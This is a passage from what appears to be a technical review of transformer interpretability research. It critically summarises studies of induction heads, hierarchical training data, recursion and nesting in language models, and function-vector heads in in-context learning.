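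Each artificial document repeats its own structure heavily but shares no vocabulary or grammatical conventions with the others, unlike documents in a natural language, which share words and grammar. These documents may therefore exaggerate how much a model gains by looking back at earlier text.

### Parallel phrases in natural text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for similar repetition in web text. They counted two phrases as parallel if both seemed to follow the same template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one small step on the earlier phrases in a passage and checked whether this improved its prediction of the end of a later one. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

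They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one in the strongest pairs and continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on nine tasks taught by example, relative to models that continued on clean text:

| Tokens replaced | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context but aren't in parallel phrases | 17.5% |
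| Parallel phrases, but sparing exact repeats | 37.9% |
| All parallel phrases | 51.1% |

After ordinary training on 128 examples, the models did as well as those from the random-token condition, so they had not simply forgotten the tasks. The third row is hard to explain by literal copying alone, because the exact repeats were still in the text and yet the models lost 82 per cent of their accuracy even on the task of copying the input. Chen and colleagues conclude that models generalise between different kinds of parallel phrase.

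The figures probably overstate the effect of leaving parallel phrases out of the training data from the start. The models had already learned to use such phrases, and the altered text penalized this by putting noise exactly where a parallel phrase would have helped. Training from scratch would be a cleaner test, but the researchers lacked the computing power.

### Three phenomena from one hierarchy

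Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, make the broader claim that induction heads, function vectors and self-repair all follow from a single property of the training text. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that a model builds from the examples in a prompt. Self-repair occurs when a researcher ablates one part of a model and other parts compensate, as happened with the name-mover heads in GPT-2.

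The property is a hierarchy of hidden variables. A global variable, such as the subject of a document, influences local ones, such as the topic of each paragraph, and both influence the words. Apart from a technical condition, the theory assumes that some tokens in the text depend on both levels, that the text contains evidence about both, and that separate passages provide independent evidence about the global variable, each through its own local variable. It also assumes that the model's learning from one passage hardly interferes with its learning from another, and that additional evidence for the right token brings diminishing returns.

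The best possible prediction then requires an estimate of the global variable Z from several passages, whose evidence simply adds up:

```
log P(Z | text) = log P(Z) + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_m − log P(text)
```

Each e is the evidence from one passage. Rohweder and colleagues identify the gathering of evidence with induction heads and the resulting estimate with function vectors. Because the passages hardly interfere in training, different parts of the model specialise in different passages. These parts all estimate the same variable, so if one is lost, the others can make up for it.

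The argument from evidence to induction heads is weak. The mathematics shows which information a good predictor must combine, but not that any attention head must find an earlier copy of the current token. A recurrent network, which has no attention heads, would need the same information.

The derivation of self-repair also depends heavily on one approximation. According to the theorem, removing one of two specialised parts does not, on average, reduce support for the right token. The proof requires the removed part's average contribution to be roughly zero once the global variable and the other parts' output are known. This is a strong assumption, because a part that estimates the variable well would presumably push towards the right token.

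### Hierarchical and flat toy data

The experiments make a controlled comparison between hierarchical and flat toy data. Each hierarchical sequence has 16 segments of eight tokens and one global variable with four possible values. Each segment also has its own local variable with 16 possible values. The first six tokens of a segment give evidence about its local variable, the seventh is a fixed cue, and the eighth depends on both variables, mostly on the global one. The flat data also have segments and local variables, but no global variable.

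Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, with one model in each pair trained on hierarchical data and the other on flat data. The models trained on hierarchical data scored consistently higher for induction heads, function vectors and self-repair after the removal of single heads, while those trained on flat data scored near zero. The differences are reported as Cohen's d, here the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation across pairs. It ranged from 1.82 for self-repair at the end of training to 4.46 for function vectors over the whole of training, which is large enough to mean that the effect appeared reliably across runs. When they removed whole layers instead of single heads, the difference in self-repair was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

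They conclude that hierarchy is an "absolute necessity" for the three phenomena, but the flat data can't establish this. Without the global variable, the segments are unrelated, so nothing before the current segment helps a model predict it. The comparison therefore removes both the hierarchy and every reason to use distant context. The problem is especially clear with the function-vector score, which measures whether activations from the earlier segments help with the last one. In the flat data, those segments contain no useful information to transfer.

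The fixed cue offers a simpler explanation for the induction heads. In the hierarchical data, the same global variable influences every token that follows a cue, so the tokens after earlier cues are good predictors of the token after the current one. An induction head could use them directly, but in the flat data it would gain nothing. A fairer control would keep the global variable and drop the local ones, leaving a single level that all segments share.

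### Grammar, n-grams and OLMo-1B

A larger experiment by Rohweder and colleagues has a similar weakness. They trained two 17-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, one on text from a grammar that builds documents out of sections, paragraphs and sentences, and the other on text from an n-gram process, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. They compared both models with OLMo-1B, an open model trained on natural text.

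In the grammar-trained model, the induction score rose sharply around 6,000 training steps, and function vectors strengthened from about the same point. The model also showed more self-repair than OLMo-1B. The n-gram model developed none of the three phenomena. Rohweder and colleagues did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, to save computing time, so the comparison with natural text covers only induction and self-repair.

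They describe the development of induction heads in the grammar-trained model as comparable to that in OLMo-1B, but the timing is far from what one would expect from natural text. At 1,024 texts of 512 tokens per step, 6,000 steps amount to about 3 billion tokens, while the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to natural text predicts induction heads after about 0.5 billion. Aoyama and colleagues avoided OLMo models in their study of timing because the first public snapshots come after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

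The two artificial corpora differ in more than hierarchy. The grammar reshuffles which words are common and which are rare for each document, so the beginning of a document helps predict the vocabulary of the rest. The n-gram process ranks its tokens in the same order in every context, and only their probabilities vary. A model can store these probabilities in its weights, and looking further back then doesn't improve its predictions. An n-gram corpus with a new ranking for each document would better test whether hierarchy matters.

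Even if hierarchy turned out to be essential, that would not show that recursion is essential too, because the theory requires only two levels, a subject and its topics. The grammar used in the experiments is recursive, since a statement can consist of two joined statements, but the theory does not use this property.

### One shared hidden variable

A much simpler experiment suggests that a single level may be enough. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained a transformer on filler words interrupted by a name, which was always "Mr. Wonka" in half of the sequences and always "Mr. Dursley" in the other half. The only hidden variable was which of the two sources a sequence came from. The best possible loss on the surname is ln 2 (0.69 nats) after the first "Mr." and zero after every later one, because the first surname identifies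 the source.

The trained model followed this pattern. Its training loss also had the bump that Olsson and colleagues had linked to the formation of induction heads. Riechers and colleagues measured only the loss, so their experiment doesn't establish that induction heads formed. They also found the same bump in a recurrent network, where attention heads can't have caused it. The bump is therefore weaker evidence for induction heads in other models too.

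They argue more generally that in-context learning of this kind follows from good prediction, whatever the architecture. If training text comes from many sources, the first tokens of a passage help identify its source, so the loss falls as the passage goes on. They worked this out for sequences of coin flips, where each sequence comes from a coin with its own bias. As the number of different coins grows, the excess loss after ℓ flips approaches 1/(2ℓ) nats, so seeing twice as many flips halves it. Nested grammar can also produce a power law of this general kind, so a smooth fall in loss along real text doesn't favor one explanation over the other.

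Edelman and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Aoyama and colleagues, provide more direct evidence about the heads. They trained models on sequences built from two to eight distinct symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before, and they drew a new table of probabilities for each sequence. The models first predicted all symbols equally, then learned to count the symbols in the context, and finally learned to count which symbol had followed which. To do this last step, they formed induction heads that attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The table is a hidden variable shared across the context, and the data contain no hierarchy or nesting.

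### Bursts, rare items and repeated pairs

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) had already offered an explanation that did not involve grammar. Chan and colleagues trained models on sequences of eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a final picture to label. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times, much as an unusual name recurs within one article. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or look back at the earlier pairs. To distinguish these strategies, Chan and colleagues tested the models on new characters with arbitrary labels, which a model could find only by looking back.

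In-context learning needed both bursts and many different characters. It became stronger when a character could have several labels or when its pictures varied more. These conditions all make memorising harder or less useful. At first, the models that were good at looking back were poor at remembering labels. They managed both when character frequencies followed a power law close to that of words in many languages, with a few very common characters to memorise and many rare ones to look up.

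Recurrent networks of the same size failed to learn in context from these data, although one had succeeded with Wonka and Dursley. This may be because a network given two known names only has to remember which source it is reading, whereas for a new character it must find a specific earlier picture and retrieve its label, a task well suited to attention heads. However, Chan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the result does not identify the heads responsible.

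Aoyama and colleagues did measure the heads, and they varied the repetition in the text directly. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that bring back an earlier token A that had been followed by a different token, B. Reliability is how often B then follows again. They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations and found an approximate boundary for the formation of induction heads:

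```
reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)
```

For induction heads to form when 1 per cent of tokens repeat an earlier token A, the token B that followed A before must follow it again about 89 per cent of the time. If half of the tokens are repeats, about 20 per cent is enough. The reliability with which B follows A matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed when the frequency of repeats was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.3, but not when these values were swapped, even though the text contained just as many repeated pairs. This makes sense, because a head that looks up what came next is useful only if the same thing tends to come next again.

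In a further experiment, they built the probabilities for each pair of tokens from scratch. Induction heads formed without hierarchy whenever repeats were frequent and reliable enough and each token affected the next. Word categories and a natural distribution of word frequencies mattered only near the boundary where heads began to form. For example, with a repeat frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in the text that had both features. When each token was independent of the one before, no head scored well on prefix matching, even with very frequent and reliable repeats, though other measures showed traces of similar behaviour.

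Hidden variables and repetition are compatible explanations. A story about Mrs Abernathy repeats "Mrs Abernathy" because the same character is present throughout, so a shared hidden variable may be the usual source of reliable repeats. A hierarchy of topics, a flat set of sources, or a loop in a compositional grammar would also produce them. Testing whether hierarchy contributes anything more would require comparing hierarchical and flat text whose repeats are equally frequent and equally reliable. Rohweder and colleagues did not control for the frequency or the reliability of repeats.

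## How far transformers learn recursion itself (2021–2026)

Nested text could help a model without teaching it a rule for nesting. Natural sentences rarely nest more than two levels deep, so shortcuts that work at one or two levels would predict them about as well as the full recursive rule. The difference shows only in unusual cases, such as deeper sentences, longer gaps or misleading words. Researchers have tested language models on such cases and looked inside small models for the recursive rule.

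### Agreement across a nested clause

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences, checking whether the model gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

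The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentences left out "near the cabinet". When the phrase was added, all four did worse than chance on that verb if "man" was singular and the other two nouns were plural. They still did better than chance on the outer verb, although it was further from its subject. The failure had little to do with deep nesting, since these sentences contain only one clause inside another.

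A model that ignored grammar altogether would score about 50 per cent, so something must have pushed these models towards the wrong verb. One possibility is that they combined several rules. Since a transformer adds up the contributions of its parts, a rule that finds the true subject can compete with cruder ones. Here is an example with invented weights, in which positive numbers favour a plural verb:

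| Nouns | Outer noun | True subject | Nearest noun | General lean to plural | Total | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys, man | +1 | −2.5 | −1 | +0.6 | −1.9 | holds (right) |
| keys, man, cabinets | +1 | −2.5 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | hold (wrong) |
| key, men, cabinet | −1 | +2.5 | −1 | +0.6 | +1.1 | hold (right) |

These weights reproduce GPT-2's pattern, including the bias towards plural verbs that Lakretz and colleagues observed. In this example, the model finds the subject and gives it the most weight, but the other rules together outweigh it. A model can therefore score below chance even when it has learned some structure.

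Lampinen objected that the comparison with people was unfair because the human subjects had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received none (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model, putting a few example sentences before each test sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and the version with 70 billion did better than people on almost all the structures. With eight examples, both improved significantly. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people were near chance the first few times they met the hardest sentences, even after training.

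Size alone apparently doesn't explain Chinchilla's high scores, since Millière notes that GPT-3, a larger model, failed the difficult condition without examples. Two example sentences can hardly teach a model English grammar, so Chinchilla must already have learned most of what the task requires. The examples may have led it to give more weight to the true subject. They may also have provided a template to follow, so its scores don't establish that it uses a recursive procedure.

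### Deeper sentences and the models of 2025

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested language models on sentences with one to six levels of centre-embedding, in which one clause interrupts another. Half of the 360 sentences described plausible events, such as a mouse evading a cat. The other half had the same structure but mismatched actors and actions, such as an elephant neighing at a horse. A model that relied only on structure should do equally well on both.

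They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without written reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80 per cent at one level to between 24 and 52 per cent at six. The table shows Claude's accuracy, in per cent, on the easiest questions, such as who startled the dog:

| Levels of nesting | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
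| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

When Claude answered directly, it evidently relied more on plausibility as the nesting got deeper. The implausible sentences also used different words from the plausible ones, but this can't explain much of the gap between them, since that gap was under four points at one level of nesting. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, most of the gap disappeared.

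This result counts against *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), which claims there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle centre embedding. Written reasoning gives models both. Examples also seem to help. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites a finding by Hardt that models handle centre-embedded sentences almost perfectly when given examples.

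### What a transformer stores about phrases

High scores still do not show which procedure a model uses. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on strings from invented grammars, so they knew the correct analysis of every string. Their main grammars have a root symbol, five levels of phrases and a bottom level of tokens. Each phrase consists of two or three units from the next level down. The hardest grammar uses only three tokens, and its strings are typically 200 to 300 tokens long, so a short stretch could belong to many phrases.

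The standard way to analyse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. A much smaller grammar illustrates the method:

```
S → A B
A → 1 2  |  2 1
B → 1 1  |  2 2
```

For the string "1 2 1 1", the method records which phrases could account for each stretch:

| Positions | Tokens | Possible phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 2 | A |
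| 2–3 | 2 1 | A |
| 3–4 | 1 1 | B |
| 1–4 | 1 2 1 1 | S, made of the A at 1–2 and the B at 3–4 |

The A at positions 2–3 is a false lead because it leaves a single 1 on each side. The method can find the S by combining the stored A and B, without rereading the tokens.

Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of a similar process in their models. On the hardest grammar, probes of models that encode relative positions identified the phrases containing each token with 93 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the level, compared with 45 to 71 per cent for an untrained network. Information about a phrase was available at or next to its last token, and the last tokens of phrases attended strongly to the last tokens of neighbouring phrases. In the small example, position 4 would hold "B", read "A" from position 2 and record "S".

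They conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, though it has too many variants for them to say which one the models use. However, probes give only correlational evidence, and one of their comparisons weakens the argument from attention. For this comparison, they trained a model whose heads always averaged over a fixed number of previous tokens, so it could not direct its attention to the ends of phrases. Probes recovered the phrases from this model just as well. Its predictions were less accurate, with an average divergence from the true probabilities of 0.0011, compared with 0.0004 for the best model. Attention to phrase ends therefore seems to improve prediction, but a model can encode the phrases without it.

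The main grammars also lack recursion in the sense used here. Each level has its own symbols, so no phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind, and every string has the same depth. A model could learn a separate procedure for each level, and Allen-Zhu and Li found different heads working at different levels. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) adds that this line of work doesn't explain how training produces such procedures or how much data this requires.

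### Length and depth

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small transformers on grammars with real recursion. One of them has only two rules:

```
S → x               with probability p
S → ( S and S )     with probability 1 − p
```

Each S contains on average 2(1 − p) further S phrases directly inside it. If a model makes the same average error C on every phrase, regardless of context, its total error per string is

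```
C / (1 − 2(1 − p))  =  C / (2p − 1)
```

The total error is 1.25 C for p = 0.9 and 5 C for p = 0.6. It grows without limit as p approaches one half, only because the strings contain more phrases. A rising total error on recursive text therefore does not by itself show that nesting is difficult for a model.

A second experiment separated the effects of length and depth. Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on nested parentheses, then tested it on increasingly long beginnings of strings. Some stayed shallow and others got deeper with each step, but the correct next-token probabilities were always the same. The model's error stayed low as shallow strings grew longer but rose as strings got deeper. Adding other text at the start, even ungrammatical text, made little difference. Very deep strings are rare in such training data, so training put little pressure on the model to predict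 them correctly, but a general procedure for nesting would have handled them anyway.

Schulz and colleagues also found that their models improved on all parts of a grammar in parallel instead of mastering the simple parts first. This doesn't fit the idea that a model learns small phrases and then uses them to build larger ones. Earlier work found distinct stages of learning, but it used grammars without recursion and tested only how well models predicted the final token.

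### Shortcuts for recursive functions

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, worked out what some models had learned instead. One task was to add one to a binary number. Here b stands for all the digits before the last:

```
next(1)  = 10
next(b0) = b1
next(b1) = next(b) followed by 0
```

The third rule is recursive. For example, next(1011) is next(101) followed by 0, which is next(10) followed by 00, or 1100.

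The researchers trained a small transformer on the numbers from 1 to 131,072, to almost perfect accuracy. They then altered tokens and position information as it wrote an answer, to see what its next steps depended on. For numbers in the usual left-to-right order, the model found the last zero, copied everything before it, wrote a 1 and filled the remaining places with zeros. This correctly turns 1011 into 1100 without any recursion.

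The shortcut relies on locating a zero, but a number such as 111 has none, and its successor, 1000, is one digit longer. Zhang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on numbers made up entirely of ones, and it got all of them wrong. In 91 per cent of these failures, its answer was one zero too short. Only 17 of the 131,072 training numbers have this form, so the shortcut caused few errors in training. Repeating the rare cases in the training data helped a great deal, but the researchers had to discover the shortcut to know which cases to repeat.

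Their other task was listing the values in a branching tree. The models could list each parent before its branches, even for new trees, because the input already gave the values in that order, so they could ignore the brackets. They failed completely when the parent had to come between its left and right branches, which requires knowing where the left branch ends. When the researchers divided the task into steps, models learned to strip away a fixed number of brackets, and those with more attention heads could handle more complex trees. The models seem to have learned separate solutions for particular depths rather than one rule that applies at any depth.

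### Sentences that teach structure

The training text strongly influences whether a model learns shortcuts. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. All the training questions fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules gave different questions for the test sentences. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

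The training text also included statements that the model only had to repeat, and Qin and colleagues varied how many of these were centre-embedded. None of the 50 training runs learned the correct rule when no statements were centre-embedded, but most did when all of them were. The models probably learned the structure from predicting each statement the first time it appeared, since copying it doesn't require knowing the structure. Training was less stable on mixtures. When a tenth of the statements lacked centre embedding, some runs settled on the correct rule, others settled on the wrong one, and some kept switching between them.

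This is good evidence for reading (d), that a property of the training text gives rise to a mechanism, because the researchers changed only the text. The mechanism may be modest, though, since the correct rule requires a model to distinguish the main clause from an embedded one, but not to handle unlimited nesting.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) identified two heads that help close brackets and quotation marks in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. Many of the predictions that suffered most when either head was ablated involved such pairs. The paper describes these heads as learning skip n-grams, which are common combinations of tokens that may have gaps between them. For instance, an opening bracket followed later by a closing quotation mark might make a closing bracket more likely.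 Such associations can handle familiar kinds of nesting without a general rule. Two other heads in the model were induction heads, so it used partly separate components for copying and for closing brackets.

### Nesting in one pass and in several

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many rounds of attention it can do before it outputs the next token. To evaluate ((2 + 3) × 4) + 1, it must add 2 and 3 to get 5, then multiply by 4 to get 20, then add 1 to get 21. If each layer resolves one level, this expression needs three layers, and an expression with seven levels needs seven.

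Transformers can sometimes handle more than one level of nesting per layer, because a layer can process many phrases at once and some tasks have quicker methods. For example, closing brackets of a single type only requires counting those still open. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that a two-layer transformer with the right weights could model their nested parentheses to great depth, but that training fails to find those weights. They also cite theoretical work showing that transformers cannot fully capture context-free grammars. So a single pass can handle nesting only up to some bound, which depends on the task and the weights, and trained models may handle much less than their architecture allows.

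Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit because the model runs all its layers again for every token it writes. Once "2 + 3 = 5" is in the text, the model can read the 5 directly on its next pass, and the remaining problem is one level shallower. A model that can reliably resolve one level can work through many by repeating the same step, much as Hahn and Goyal's small models did with two functions.

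Schulz and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a small test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The Instant version solved all five long, shallow arithmetic expressions but only two of five with fewer terms and seven levels of nesting. The Thinking version, which reasons before it answers, solved them all in three to four minutes each, though it may have used a calculator.

Written steps can also introduce errors. In tests by Madhusudan and colleagues, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the hardest questions about six-level sentences from below 20 to about 60 per cent. But it lowered accuracy from 95.0 to 82.5 per cent on simpler questions about one-level implausible sentences, such as how many animals or people a sentence mentions. Claude and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sometimes counted correctly at first, then changed to a wrong answer later in their reasoning.

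## Other heads turn out to matter more for tasks given by example (2023–2026)

To continue "pomme: apple, chien: dog, pain:", a model has to work out the rule the examples share and apply it to "pain". In 2023, two research groups found that a model compresses much of the information about this rule into a single vector, which they could take from one prompt and insert into another.

### Function vectors

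Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. To find the vector for opposites in GPT-J, an open model with 448 attention heads, they first ran the model on lists of word pairs such as "big: small" and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed a task. While the model read a shuffled list, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct lists and measured

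```
effect(head) = P(right answer after replacement) − P(right answer before)
```

They averaged this effect over many tasks. The ten heads with the largest averages are the function-vector heads. The function vector for opposites is the sum of these heads' average outputs on the correct lists of opposites.

To test the vector, they gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. This was the average accuracy over six tasks, in per cent:

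| | No examples | Examples with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 39.1 |
| GPT-J with function vector | 57.5 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 with function vector | 83.8 | 96.5 |

They tested only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so these percentages are shares of those questions. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continued 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x, but with the vector it did so 68 per cent of the time.

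The vector seems to trigger a task rather than perform it. Adding it to the late layers has little effect, which suggests that the layers after the point where it is added carry out the task. For the French word list, a function vector could represent "translate into English", while the link between "pain" and "bread" would come from elsewhere in the model.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, instead took the entire residual stream at one position. They typically ran a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", recorded the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer, and inserted it at the arrow in the bare prompt "Corn →". Across 18 tasks, this preserved 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that models reach with examples, while the bare prompt alone gave 10 to 20 per cent. The vector could not contain the answer for corn because it came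 from a prompt about plums. When they combined examples of one task with the vector of another, the model mostly followed the vector. For instance, it capitalised a letter 77 per cent of the time although the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet.

Later work has looked at how models build these vectors. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) found that the lower layers of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, use the previous examples to represent each new one, before the model combines them. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some candidate function-vector heads respond to the examples but work against the right answer.

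### Removing one kind of head or the other

Function-vector heads resemble induction heads on tasks given by example, but not all of them attended the way induction heads do when Todd and colleagues tested them on other text with repeated tokens. In GPT-J, function-vector heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples. An induction head at the final colon would do the same, because the answers followed the earlier colons.

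The strongest case for induction heads came from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with averages. In Llama, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. In one task, the model saw ten letter sequences with labels, "Foo" for alternating letters such as X H X H and "Bar" for random ones, and had to label another. In a second task, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing would score 50 per cent on both. Llama's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

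| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

InternLM2 showed the same pattern, but it lost less performance than Llama on these two tasks when the top 3 per cent of heads were removed. The heads also mattered for ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether sentences were subjective. On that task, removing the 1 per cent of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 64 per cent of the benefit from ten examples, compared with 12 per cent when random heads were removed.

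In a further test, they left the heads in place but prevented them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. This reduced performance about as much as removing the heads did in Llama, and more than removing them did in InternLM2. They took this as evidence that the heads work by matching and copying. The result shows that the heads need to read from those positions, but not what information they take from them. The blocked tokens included the labels, so a head that used the labels to form a function vector would have failed too.

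Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested induction heads and function-vector heads separately, taking the top 2 per cent of heads of each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. Yet in most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Removing many of the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes function-vector heads.

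To avoid this, they removed up to 20 per cent of heads of one kind while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

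Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between tokens 50 and 500, gave the opposite ranking. It depended more on induction heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. This supports the suspicion that the measure mostly reflects copying. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found both rankings in three more models. But removing many induction heads did more damage to a model that had gained layers during training, and to one that runs the same layers repeatedly, than to an ordinary model.

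The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on tasks given by example, but selected induction heads for where they attend in repeated random tokens, so one would expect function-vector heads to matter more for tasks given by example. They used different tasks for selection and testing, but most came from the same collection. Their result shows that a head's score on repeated random tokens is a poor guide to its importance for such tasks. It leaves open whether function-vector heads also do some matching.

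The choice of tasks also explains part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. Heads that copy should matter more for extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt and can be copied. Labelling with "Foo" and "Bar" is extractive, but many of the 19 tasks were abstractive, meaning that the model had to produce an answer that wasn't in the prompt, such as a translation.

Speech is an intermediate case. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, studied a version of Llama-2-7B that reads a written sentence and speaks it. Removing the top induction heads eliminated its ability to learn this task from examples. The prompt already contained the written words, so the heads may have tracked the model's position in the sentence, much as the translation head found by Olsson and colleagues did.

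### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight training snapshots of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

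They propose two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone to a better mechanism that replaces it, or these heads may handle both induction and function vectors, so that their induction scores fall as they split their attention between the two. They say the second view doesn't easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores also turned out to be important. But the first view doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

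Accuracy on tasks given by example began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before strong function-vector heads formed. This fits reading (c), that forming one mechanism makes later skills possible, but it is only a correlation. By contrast, researchers in 2025 intervened in training.

### Matching by meaning

If function-vector heads can develop from induction heads, they may perform a more abstract version of the same operation. Several recent papers describe heads that match something other than individual tokens and call this induction.

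One example is the whole-word heads that Feucht and colleagues found. Copying token by token can't align "pommes de terre" with "potatoes" because the two have different numbers of tokens. Whole-word heads attend to the last token of the next word, where a model tends to collect the whole word's meaning. If the next word is "windowpane", divided into "window", "p" and "ane", a token-level head attends to "window" and a whole-word head attends to "ane".

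Feucht and colleagues call these concept induction heads. In their ablations, translation depended on concept heads, and copying nonsense depended on token-level heads. Either kind was enough to put English words in capitals. The separation between the two kinds was weaker for single-token words, and one of the strongest token-level heads in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words. In OLMo-2-7b, some concept heads had copied individual tokens earlier in training, which resembles the change Yin and Steinhardt observed.

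The most detailed account of abstract matching is Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave models up to twelve sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after complaints, followed by a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the main steps are:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers carry the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. The residual stream at "bar" then represents both the label and the fact that a complaint came before it.
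2. Two later heads help to represent the class of the new sentence at the end of the prompt.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the classes recorded at the labels and carry over the matching label.

This is the induction circuit, except that it matches the class of a sentence instead of a token. Gao and Gao tested the matching and the copying separately by changing the prompt. Swapping the labels affected the answer by changing what the upper heads copied, while replacing a sentence with one from the other class affected it by changing what they matched. Replacing a sentence with another from the same class made almost no difference.

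Removing twenty of the matching heads lowered the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one by 0.74 nats, roughly halving the odds. Removing random heads had almost no effect. The same algorithm appeared in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but different heads carried it out.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads that scored highest on the usual induction test kept many of the matching heads attending to the start of the prompt, where they copy nothing useful. Removing these sixteen increased the model's preference for the right label by about one nat. This is strong evidence for reading (b), that the same algorithm recurs in different parts of a model, and evidence against reading (a), that the different skills need the same parts.

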